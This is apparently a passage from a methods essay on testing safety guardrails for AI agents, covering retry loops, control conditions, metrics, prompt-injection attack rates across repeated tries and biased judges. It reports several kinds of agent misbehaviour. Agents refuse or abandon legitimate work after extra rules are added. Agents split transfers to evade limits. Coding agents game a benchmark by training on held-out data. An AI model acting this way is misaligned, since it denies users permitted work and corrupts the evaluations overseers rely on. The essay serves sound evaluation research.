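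Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing budget between generating solutions and checking them. In their main fit, the best number of solutions grew with the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew with the budget to the power 0.39. A tenfold budget therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. These ratios are not universal, however. Iyengar tested an adaptation of this rule and several other fixed rules on other models and verifiers, and each rule fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in some setting.

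A guardrail usually checks each action only once, and often briefly, so it uses much less compute than the checks in this experiment did. It may also catch a dangerous action that would win a majority vote among the agent's proposals. The result is a good reason to count the checks, but it doesn't show that they are wasteful.

### A full set of conditions

A fair comparison needs several versions of the same system to separate the effects of the check, the retry and the advice. In the table, each row after the first lists the version it should be compared with.

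| Version | Compare with | The difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | – |
| Check and stop at the first rejection | No checker | The effect of blocking |
| Check with blind resampling | Check and stop | The value of extra attempts |
| Check with bare denial | Blind resampling | The effect of seeing the rejected proposal and the refusal |
| Check with fixed or mismatched advice | Bare denial | General advice |
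| Check with true feedback | Fixed or mismatched advice | Information about this rejection |
| Random rejections at the same rate, with blind resampling | Check with blind resampling | Whether the checker rejects the right proposals |

The differences in the second to sixth rows add up to the whole gain over no checker. In the earlier one-step example, blocking lowered safe completion by 4.0 points, blind retries raised it by 18.2 and good advice raised it by 1.4. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because extra attempts don't help without a checker to select among them.

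All the versions with a real check need the same checker and threshold, and those that allow retries need the same retry limit. Every agent also needs the same rules in its first prompt, or the rejection messages will give some agents instructions that the others lack.

If the guarded agent is told that a guardrail exists, the unguarded agent should be told the same. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated command-line environment that a gate would screen their actions. The agents gave up more often than predicted from records of runs without the notice. If only the guarded agent gets such a notice, part of the guardrail's measured effect will come from the notice.

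Mismatched advice is harder to construct than it looks. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, used a placebo based on a different failure of the same tool call, so the placebo still contained most of the right wording. A message from an unrelated rejection would have been a cleaner control. The study also compared the real message with a neutral one padded to the same length, which keeps the effect of a longer prompt from being mistaken for the effect of useful content.

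Testing the parts of the message separately can be even more informative. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of alternative tools from their notice but kept the warning, completion fell back to the level without any notice. Restoring the list added 11.4 points. Delaying the warning made no detectable difference. The list was apparently the useful part, and a team could also give it to an agent that has no monitor.

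### Random rejections

When each rejection leads to a cautious action, a checker that rejects more often will usually prevent more harm, even if it rejects the wrong things. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *WAtcher*, in tests of a simulated robot. Their checker, Safe-Guard, predicts the outcome of the next short sequence of movements. If the risk looks high, the robot backs away a little and plans again. The team compared Safe-Guard with random rejections at the same rate and with a perfect detector that rejected exactly the hazardous sequences. Each row covers 80 trials.

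| | Trials with a hazard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 21.3% | 86.3% |
| Random rejections | 18.8% | 85.0% |
| Safe-Guard | 6.3% | 88.8% |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 90.0% |

Random rejections account for 2.5 points of Safe-Guard's 15-point reduction in hazards, a difference of two trials that could be chance. Nearly all of the benefit came from rejecting the right movements. Even the perfect detector would have removed only 18.8 points with this retreat and this robot.

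The tests ran in simulation, so the team could also replay every proposed sequence to see what it would have done. Safe-Guard rejected 82.0% of the hazardous proposals, with a false alarm rate of 5.3%. A rival monitor with nearly the same false alarm rate rejected 69.9%.

Random rejections should have almost no effect on a language-model agent with blind resampling, as in the one-step example. If the agent does much better with random rejections than with no checker, something else is helping, such as a pause that lets a slow tool finish or a fault in the experiment.

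Random rejections are an imperfect control because they can fall anywhere in a run, whereas a real checker's rejections cluster at dangerous moments, when a message or an interruption might matter more.

### Yoked controls

A *yoked control* puts the interruptions in the same places. The method comes from psychology and is also used in education research. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* explains that researchers pair similar learners and give one of them help that adapts to that learner's needs. The other gets the same help, whether or not it fits. A difference between the two then reflects the adaptation and not the amount of help.

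With agents, it could work like this:

1. Run the guarded agent and record how many proposals the checker rejects at each step.
2. Start a control agent on the same task, with no checker.
3. Wherever the guarded partner had one rejection, discard the control's first proposal, whatever it is, and run the second. Where the partner had two rejections, discard two.
4. If the partner received messages, give the control the same messages at the same points.
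5. If the partner ran out of attempts and stopped, stop the control there too.

The control has to make its own random draws. If it reuses the guarded run's random seeds under blind resampling, it will produce the same proposals, discard the same ones and copy that run exactly.

In the one-step example, the control's replacement would be unsafe 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the guarded agent's accepted replacement. Both agents make the same number of proposals in the same situation, so the difference comes from which proposals the checker accepts.

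This holds exactly only while the two runs are in the same situation. Suppose the checker rejects the guarded agent's commands at steps 3 and 7. At step 3, the control may run the command that the checker would have blocked. By step 7, it may be working on a different part of the task, so the second interruption will come at an arbitrary moment and may make little sense, like a message about deleting files sent to an agent that is writing an email.

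The opposite problem, also noted in the education study, arises when the advice happens to fit the control. At a risky step, the control's discarded proposal may well have been unsafe too, so a warning meant for its partner could apply equally well to the control. The comparison would then understate the value of matching advice to the rejection.

### Branching from a saved state

Branching from a saved state avoids most of the drift. The team stores the files, the conversation and the remaining budget just before a rejection takes effect, then continues from that point once with a blind redraw, once with a bare denial and once with feedback. The branches share the same history and rejected proposal, and each then continues with its own live checks.

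Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested this idea on gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. They had records of 7,200 runs with no gate and a monitor's risk score for every action. For one planned gate, they first treated every refusal as the end of the run and predicted harm in 24.5% of runs. When they instead continued the blocked runs from saved states, they predicted 27.9%. When they ran the gate for real, harm occurred in 28.8% of runs.

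A check-and-stop test can therefore make a retry loop look safer than it is. The team had set a limit of 25% harm in advance. They would have approved this gate if they had treated refusals as stops, but both the saved-state runs and the live test led them to reject it.

The method depends on restoring everything that matters, and a saved folder doesn't include the state of an outside website or the memory of a running program. The team's checks covered only the files, and live harm was slightly higher than predicted in all four of its tests of retry gates.

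### Giving the baseline a way to choose

An unguarded agent with extra attempts needs a way to choose among them. If the researchers pick the right answer for it, they are measuring pass@k, an upper limit that a user could not achieve. For example, in data that Iyengar analysed, a Llama model's samples included a correct answer for 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but a majority vote chose correctly on only about 43%.

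The team should choose the selection rule before looking at the results, and the rule should use only information that the deployed agent would have. In programming, the rule can use the tests supplied with the task. Galanti and colleagues took the programs that passed these visible tests and submitted the one to which the model had given the highest average probability. If none passed, they submitted the most probable program anyway. They used separate tests to score the submitted program.

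Selecting among attempts became much harder when the model had to write its own tests. With 50 attempts on BigCodeBench, a compressed 7B model scored 67.9% using the supplied tests and 53.5% using tests it had written. The attempts were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from selection.

For actions, a simple method is to draw three proposals and run the most common kind. This helps only if the agent's usual choice is safe. If one proposal in five is unsafe and there are only two kinds of proposal, a vote among three reduces the risk of an unsafe action from 20% to 10.4%. In the disk-space example, where the agent proposes wiping the cache seven times in ten, the same vote raises the risk from 70% to 78.4%.

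The agent could also compare its own proposals and choose one, which takes one more call. If the baseline instead uses the guardrail to choose, it becomes the version with blind resampling, and the comparison no longer tests whether the guardrail is worth having.

### Cases that need special care

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so a baseline that restarts the whole task after each failure has an advantage no real user would get. The baseline should get its extra draws before any action runs. For example, an unguarded baseline could draw three proposals from the same state, as the guarded agent could in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test, and then execute one.

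If the agent normally runs without random sampling, blind redraws need a temperature above zero, and all versions should use the same one. A separate run of the plain agent at its normal setting shows whether changing the temperature affected its score. Fixed random seeds can make sampled runs repeatable. In one test by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, a model reproduced all 99 recorded runs from the same inputs and seeds, although the way a server groups requests can still change the output.

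**Loops that stop early.** An agent with a limit of three proposals may use fewer. In the one-step example it uses 1.24 on average, so a baseline that always draws three gets more than twice as many. Two loops with the same limit can also differ in cost. Verma found that blind resampling was the cheapest condition, partly because it succeeded more often and so finished sooner. Both sides should have the same stopping rule, and the study should report the number of attempts each side used as well as the limit.

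If the guarded agent finishes an easy task with half its budget unspent, the team has to decide whether the agent may use the rest on a harder task. A fixed limit per task is simpler and closer to how most agent loops work, while a shared budget is closer to how a company pays for them. Either rule is fair if the team applies it to every version of the agent.

### Testing several budgets

The result of a comparison at a single budget can depend on which budget the researchers chose. In the experiment by Singhi and colleagues, the vote did better at low budgets and the verifier did better at high ones, so a test at one budget could have favored either. Plotting safe success and unsafe success at one, two, four and eight proposals would show whether a guardrail's lead holds throughout or disappears once the baseline is allowed more attempts.

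These curves need not take much compute. Galanti and colleagues generated 50 programs per task and used that pool to calculate the expected score for every smaller number of attempts, much as the unbiased pass@k formula does.

A retry loop allows a similar shortcut if it stops the run at its limit and the agent doesn't know what the limit is. A run with a limit of eight proposals per step is then identical to a run with a limit of three until some step needs a fourth proposal. To get the result for a limit of three, the team can treat the run as stopped at that point and count any harm that had already occurred. One set of runs with a limit of eight therefore gives the results for every lower limit too. Runs with a lower limit can't give the results for a higher one, because nobody knows what the agent would have done if it hadn't been stopped. The shortcut also fails if the loop runs the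 last proposal anyway instead of stopping at the limit.

### A small design that still works

A team with little money can get most of these comparisons from one set of unguarded runs:

1. Run the agent without blocking anything, but have the checker record which proposals it would reject. Save the state at the first such proposal in each run.
2. Use the complete runs as the results for no checker. Cut each run at its first would-be rejection to get the results for check and stop.
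3. From each saved state, continue once with blind resampling and once with the full system. Add a bare denial if the claim is about the content of the advice.

Suppose there are 1,000 runs of 20 steps, and 150 of them contain a rejection, on average halfway through. Running both continuations for each of those 150 runs takes about 3,000 steps plus any retries, compared with 40,000 steps for two complete new sets of runs.

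The design also reduces noise, because the runs that feedback doesn't affect are the same in every version. Suppose feedback affects 150 of 1,000 runs and raises safe completion among them by 10 points, which is 1.5 points overall. If 30% of paired runs end differently by chance, repeating all 1,000 runs gives a typical random error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the overall effect. Branching only the 150 affected runs gives a typical error of about 4.5 points among them, less than half the 10-point effect.

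If the team can't save states, it needs complete runs of at least three versions: no checker, check with blind resampling, and the full system. It should alternate them on the same tasks, so that a change in the model or a server affects all of them equally. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a study of defences for agents, did this within a single day. But with 30 runs per condition in each of two agent programs, it could reliably detect only differences of about 34 points or more. Panthi and Abdelfattah had 114 pairs of runs per comparison and could detect differences of about 18 points. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes roughly four times as many pairs, so a team that can do only a few hundred runs should use them on two or three versions rather than all seven.

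## Which numbers should be measured and reported?

Even a careful comparison is of little use if each version of the agent gets only one percentage score, because a single score can't show if a guardrail makes the agent both safer and less useful.

In an experiment without retries, *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) tested 15 rules derived from records of coding agents' past mistakes. The rules were added as text to the instructions of Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and nothing intercepted the agent's actions. Each of the 100 test tasks contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as editing files outside the task or inventing a result, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and complete success rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3%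 of runs, which it never did without the rules. Reporting only the fall in abnormal behaviour would make the rules look much better than reporting only the refused or abandoned work.

### Proposals and executed actions

The most important distinction is between the actions an agent proposes and the actions that are carried out. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, asked two open models to move money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. On prompts that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a violation in 82% of runs and carried one out in 41%.

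According to the paper, enforcement suppressed about half of the violations. But the two rates come from different runs, and the 41% comes from the version of the bank that blocked nothing. In the version that blocked forbidden transfers, the rate of completed violations was zero by design.

The gap between attempted and completed violations may come entirely from combining the two versions of the bank. The study ran 50 prompts of each kind in each version, but it gives these rates for all 100 runs together, and no violation could succeed in one of the versions. If the agent attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs in each version, and every attempt succeeded where it could, 82 of the 100 runs would contain an attempt and 41 a completed violation. The published figures match these exactly, though the paper doesn't confirm this explanation.

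A study can avoid this problem by recording proposals and executions in the same runs. For every proposal, the log needs to include the step at which it was made, whether it was a first try or a retry, the checker's verdict, the message the agent received and whether the action ran. A separate check then labels every proposal, including the rejected ones, as safe or unsafe.

Reports should give separate rates of unsafe proposals for first proposals and retries. In the one-step example from earlier, the agent makes 1.24 proposals on average with blind retries, and a fifth of them are unsafe. Counting all unsafe proposals gives 0.25 per step, compared with 0.20 for the unguarded agent. The agent would appear more dangerous, although each proposal is as likely to be unsafe as before.

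Even first proposals are strictly comparable only up to the first rejection in a run, because the two agents' histories differ from then on.

### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Number to report |
|---|---|
| How safely does the agent choose before anything corrects it? | Share of first proposals that break a rule |
| What does it do after a rejection? | Share of retries that break a rule |
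| How much work gets done within the rules? | Safe success |
| How often does the agent finish the job by breaking them? | Unsafe success |
| How often does the guardrail leave the job unfinished? | Stopped runs |
| What could k attempts achieve with a perfect way of choosing among them? | pass@k |
| Can a user rely on the agent every time? | pass^k |
| Can a persistent attacker get through? | Attack success within k tries |

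Safe success, unsafe success and stopped runs don't cover every outcome. An agent can also fail the task without breaking a rule, or break a rule and still fail, as may have happened in some of the forced actions in *The Verifier Tax*. A results table should include both of these outcomes, so that the rates add up to 100% and the harm done in failed runs is counted.

### Succeeding once or every time

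A customer who contacts a support agent gets one run, not the best of several. *pass^k* measures this kind of reliability as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@3 of 99.9% and a pass^3 of 72.9%. The 3 in both metrics is the number of whole runs. Each run may contain its own retry loop, so a study has to report the retry limit separately.

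The unbiased estimate resembles the one for pass@k. If c of n runs succeed, it is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If seven of ten runs succeed, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three runs (29.2%) contain only successes. Cubing the 70% success rate would give 34.3%.

Like pass@k, pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. With an average success rate of 50%, pass^3 is 12.5% if every task has a 50% chance of success, but 36.5% if half the tasks have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. Putting the average success rate into the formula overstates pass@k and understates pass^k when success rates differ between tasks.

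Launch announcements sometimes list different kinds of score side by side. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra included 99.2% "within four attempts" on a reverse-engineering test. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 70% success rate per attempt would produce that score.

### Attack success depends on the number of tries

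An attacker needs only one success, so *attack success within k tries* is pass@k from the attacker's side. The defence holds only if it resists all k attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports prompt injection results at several values of k. On a benchmark of 1,804 known attacks run by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate was 0.1% with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, it rose from 0.4% with one try to 4.8% with 15. These rates are all low, but for both models the rate with 15 tries is at least ten times the rate with one.

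The gap is far larger when the attacker can adapt. In other tests, an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios had 200 tries at each scenario. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 with and without *probes*, which check tool call results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them.

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
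| Coding, older attacker, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they fully protected only two more scenarios. On computer use, the attack success rate is 0.07% when counted by attempt and 14% when counted by scenario. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A company that would notice and block an attacker after a few failures should look at a small k, while a company that processes email from anyone should look at a large k.

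The scenario figures can't be calculated from the attempt figures. If every attempt in the second row had a 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would break about 98% of the scenarios. They broke 45%, because some scenarios were much more vulnerable than others.

The choice of k can change which model looks safer. On computer use, Opus 5 let through five attacks, all in one scenario, and Fable 5.1 let through two, each in a separate scenario. Fable 5.1 looks safer by number of successful attempts, but Opus 5 looks safer by number of scenarios with at least one success. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but someone who chose the measure after seeing them could make either model look safer.

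An older system card shows a similar rise. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. With safeguards, the 200-try success rate was 57.1%.

### Why the filter should not score the result

If the same judge filters proposals and scores the result, every violation it misses counts as safe behaviour. If that judge applies fixed rules, the measured violation rate is zero by construction, as it was for *LEANGUARD*.

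Calling a language-model judge a second time doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to miss the same things again. In the earlier example with two kinds of unsafe proposal, the checker catches 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of those that are hard to see. The guardrail with unlimited blind retries reduces the share of executed actions that are unsafe from 20% to 6.5%. Suppose a fresh call to the same checker scores the executed actions with and without the guardrail. Leaving false alarms aside, it finds violations in 14.8% of the unguarded actions and 1.4% of the guarded ones. The guardrail then appears to cut violations by 90%, when the true reduction is 68%, because most of the guarded agent's remaining violations are the kind this checker usually misses.

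An independent check should use different evidence than the filter does wherever possible. The best evidence is often the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, a program inside each test environment checked whether the attack had worked. If the check applies a written policy, someone other than the guardrail's developers should turn that policy into scoring rules, as *NOMOS* did with its separate reference version.

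Whoever checks the runs should also not know which version produced them. Three people independently reviewed all 600 runs in Dai and Wang's study, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the added rules were visible in the records, so the reviewers could tell which runs had the guardrail. If they expected it to help, they could all have been biased in its favor and still agreed with each other. A team can reduce this risk by removing guardrail messages and rejected proposals from the copies it gives to reviewers.

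Hiding the model's name from the grader also helps. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

### Checking the judge

Every judge makes mistakes, so a study should measure its judge's errors against human labels. The labeled sample must include runs that the judge passed. Otherwise, the study would miss errors like those in Im's study, where the judge passed at least 10 of 11 confirmed violations.

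If the judge catches a share d of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of clean runs, the true violation rate is approximately

(flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge flags 15% of unguarded runs and 6% of guarded ones, and an audit finds that it catches 70% of violations (d) and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs (f). The corrected violation rates are 19.1% and 5.9%. But if violations in the guarded runs are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them, the corrected rate for guarded runs is 10.5%. The audit therefore has to measure d and f separately for guarded and unguarded runs.

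A small audit that finds no violations is weak evidence that violations are rare. If none of n independent cases contains a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, if reviewers examine 60 runs that the judge passed and find no violations, up to 5% of such runs could still contain one. The same rule applies to published results that report no successful attacks. With auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 browser scenarios, but up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same ten tries.

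### How many runs are enough?

For two versions with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent episodes needed for each is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. That means four out of five such experiments would detect the difference if it is real. In the one-step example, the effects of retries and advice require very different numbers:

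| Comparison | Rates | Episodes per version |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping against blind retries, safe completion | 76.0% and 94.2% | about 56 |
| Blind retries against feedback, safe completion | 94.2% and 95.6% | about 3,900 |
| Blind retries against feedback, unsafe actions | 5.0% and 4.2% | more than 10,000 |

A study of a few hundred episodes could easily show that the full system beats stopping at the first rejection, but it would have little chance of showing that the advice contributed anything.

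Branching from saved states means the second comparison requires far fewer episodes. In this example, a fifth of episodes reach a rejection. From that point, 91.2% of blind continuations and 98.1% of advised ones end safely, a difference of 6.9 points, compared with 1.4 across all episodes. About 160 saved rejections would be enough to detect this difference, which a team could collect from about 800 episodes.

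If saved states aren't available, the analysis should at least be paired by task. For yes-or-no results, *McNemar's test* uses only the tasks on which the two versions differ to check whether the split could be due to chance. For the largest model in *LEANGUARD*, the split was 43 to 30, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time.

### Repeated runs of the same task

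Repeating a task shows how reliable the agent is, but three runs of one task provide less information than single runs of three tasks. In Dai and Wang's study, the agent without the rules behaved abnormally in 207 of 300 runs, all on the same 74 of the 100 tasks. It did so in nearly every run of those tasks, so the second and third runs added little information.

The formula for judges with overlapping errors also applies to repeated runs of the same task. At a correlation of 0.8, running 100 tasks three times each gives about as much information about the average as 115 independent runs. A team that can do 300 runs will usually learn more about the average by running 300 different tasks once each, though it needs some repeats to estimate pass^k.

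The uncertainty interval has to reflect this. A *task-clustered bootstrap* repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, keeps all the runs of each task together and recalculates the difference. Dai and Wang used this method and found that their rules reduced abnormal runs by 42.3 points, with an interval of 33.0 to 51.7. Treating all the runs as independent would have given an interval of about 35.1 to 49.5, which is too narrow. They also treated the task as the unit in their significance test.

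Statistical models can separate the two kinds of variation more fully. In a report, NIST, the US standards institute, applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source.

### When identical runs differ more than the agents

Repeating one task many times shows most clearly how misleading a few runs can be. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They ran each combination of three agents and two language models 52 times. The score was the chance that the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a hidden set of a million flights.

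The average scores of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation across repeated runs of a single combination (0.0107). When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Detecting the differences they observed between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

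Keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 that switching to a larger model added to the average score. If a comparison gave one system three attempts and the other only one, readers could therefore mistake the effect of the extra attempts for that of a better model.

The seven highest scores also came from runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs did so, either by training on data reserved for evaluation or by using information from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Removing all ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. Anyone who picks the best of several runs should therefore check for violations before comparing scores.

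Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also used separate data for choosing an attempt and for scoring it. Both sets were so large that choosing on the final test set would have made almost no difference. A guardrail test with a hundred tasks is too small to rely on that. If a team tries several thresholds or rejection messages and reports the best, it should rerun that one on new tasks.

This study and Dai and Wang's each used one kind of work, so their run-to-run variation won't carry over exactly to other agents. A pilot that runs each task a few times is a better basis for choosing the sample size. The sample should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision. That difference should be chosen before seeing the results, because one picked afterward is likely to be exaggerated.

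### What benchmark operators require

Rules on attempts vary, and most of them concern capability tests. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well people and AI systems solve unfamiliar puzzles. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, a test taker gets two attempts at each test input. The organisation's current testing policy, published by ARC Prize, specifies a single run with no averaging and limits its cost to $10,000. A score can thus allow two attempts at every answer and still come from only one run of the test. (The limit is evidently flexible, since the published costs of the GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 range from about $17,000 to $50,000.)

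Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, calls for at least three runs. They also cite an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that, on 500 coding tasks, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of each task and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

Official guidance is less specific about agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes tests of agents because they raise further issues, such as reliability and the design of the surrounding software. It refers readers to other documents for these, including a draft from the US government. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's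 practices are voluntary and adds findings on the reliability of agents. A guardrail team can't rely on a common standard to make its attempts comparable with other teams', so it has to state its own rules.

### Naming the set-up

The software around a model can change a score more than the choice of model does. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version of the test, without naming the set-up. This omission matters because an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had a best score of 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

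There is no reason to attribute this gap to retries. The standard set-up lets the model keep only its own written notes, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. On the games that both solved, the adapted set-up used 49% fewer tokens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol.

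The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for leading with the higher score. Readers can also misjudge progress when results aren't labelled with their set-up. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, but the set-up changed along with the model. ARC Prize now says it will add these labels to each result.

Sometimes most of the responses in a test come from a model other than the one named. In the coding test with the older attacker, a safety classifier redirected most requests from Fable 5.1 to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses. Every successful attack without probes was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The overall rate of 9.26% correctly describes what a user would experience, but it almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. Anthropic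 also disclosed that a changed default setting had caused models to reason before answering in some runs that earlier system cards labeled "without thinking".

Reports should also include token counts, because dollar costs alone don't show why one run cost more than another. In one of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's comparisons, the same job on the same model cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the provider could reuse more of the cheaper agent's earlier input at a discount.

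### A sample results table

**All the details and numbers in this example are invented.** Four versions of an office agent each run three times on the same 400 tasks, for 1,200 runs per version. Every version uses the same model at a temperature of 0.8 and has the full safety policy in its first prompt. All versions with a checker use the same one. The versions with retries allow up to three proposals per step and stop the run if the checker rejects all three. A program inspects the final files and messages to determine whether a run broke the policy. Two reviewers, who don't know which version produced each run, audit 100 runs per version, including 50 that the program passed.

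| | No checker | Check and stop | Check, blind retries | Check, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposals** | | | | |
| Unsafe first proposals, up to the first rejection | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Unsafe retries | – | – | 31% | 14% |
| **Outcomes of all runs** | | | | |
| Safe success | 58.0% | 47.0% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Unsafe success | 17.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Violation, task not completed | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
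| Stopped, no violation | 0% | 33.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Other failure, no violation | 20.0% | 14.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| **Three runs of each task** | | | | |
| Safe success in all three (pass^3) | 39% | 27% | 44% | 48% |
| Violation in at least one | 34% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| **Average use per run** | | | | |
| Executed actions | 12.0 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Proposals, including rejected ones | 12.0 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
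| Tokens, including checks | 61,000 | 58,000 | 84,000 | 86,000 |
| Cost, including checks | $0.20 | $0.19 | $0.27 | $0.28 |
| **Change in safe success from the column to the left** | | | | |
| Percentage points, with task-clustered 95% interval | – | −11.0 (−15.0 to −7.0) | +16.0 (+12.1 to +19.9) | +3.0 (−0.7 to +6.7) |
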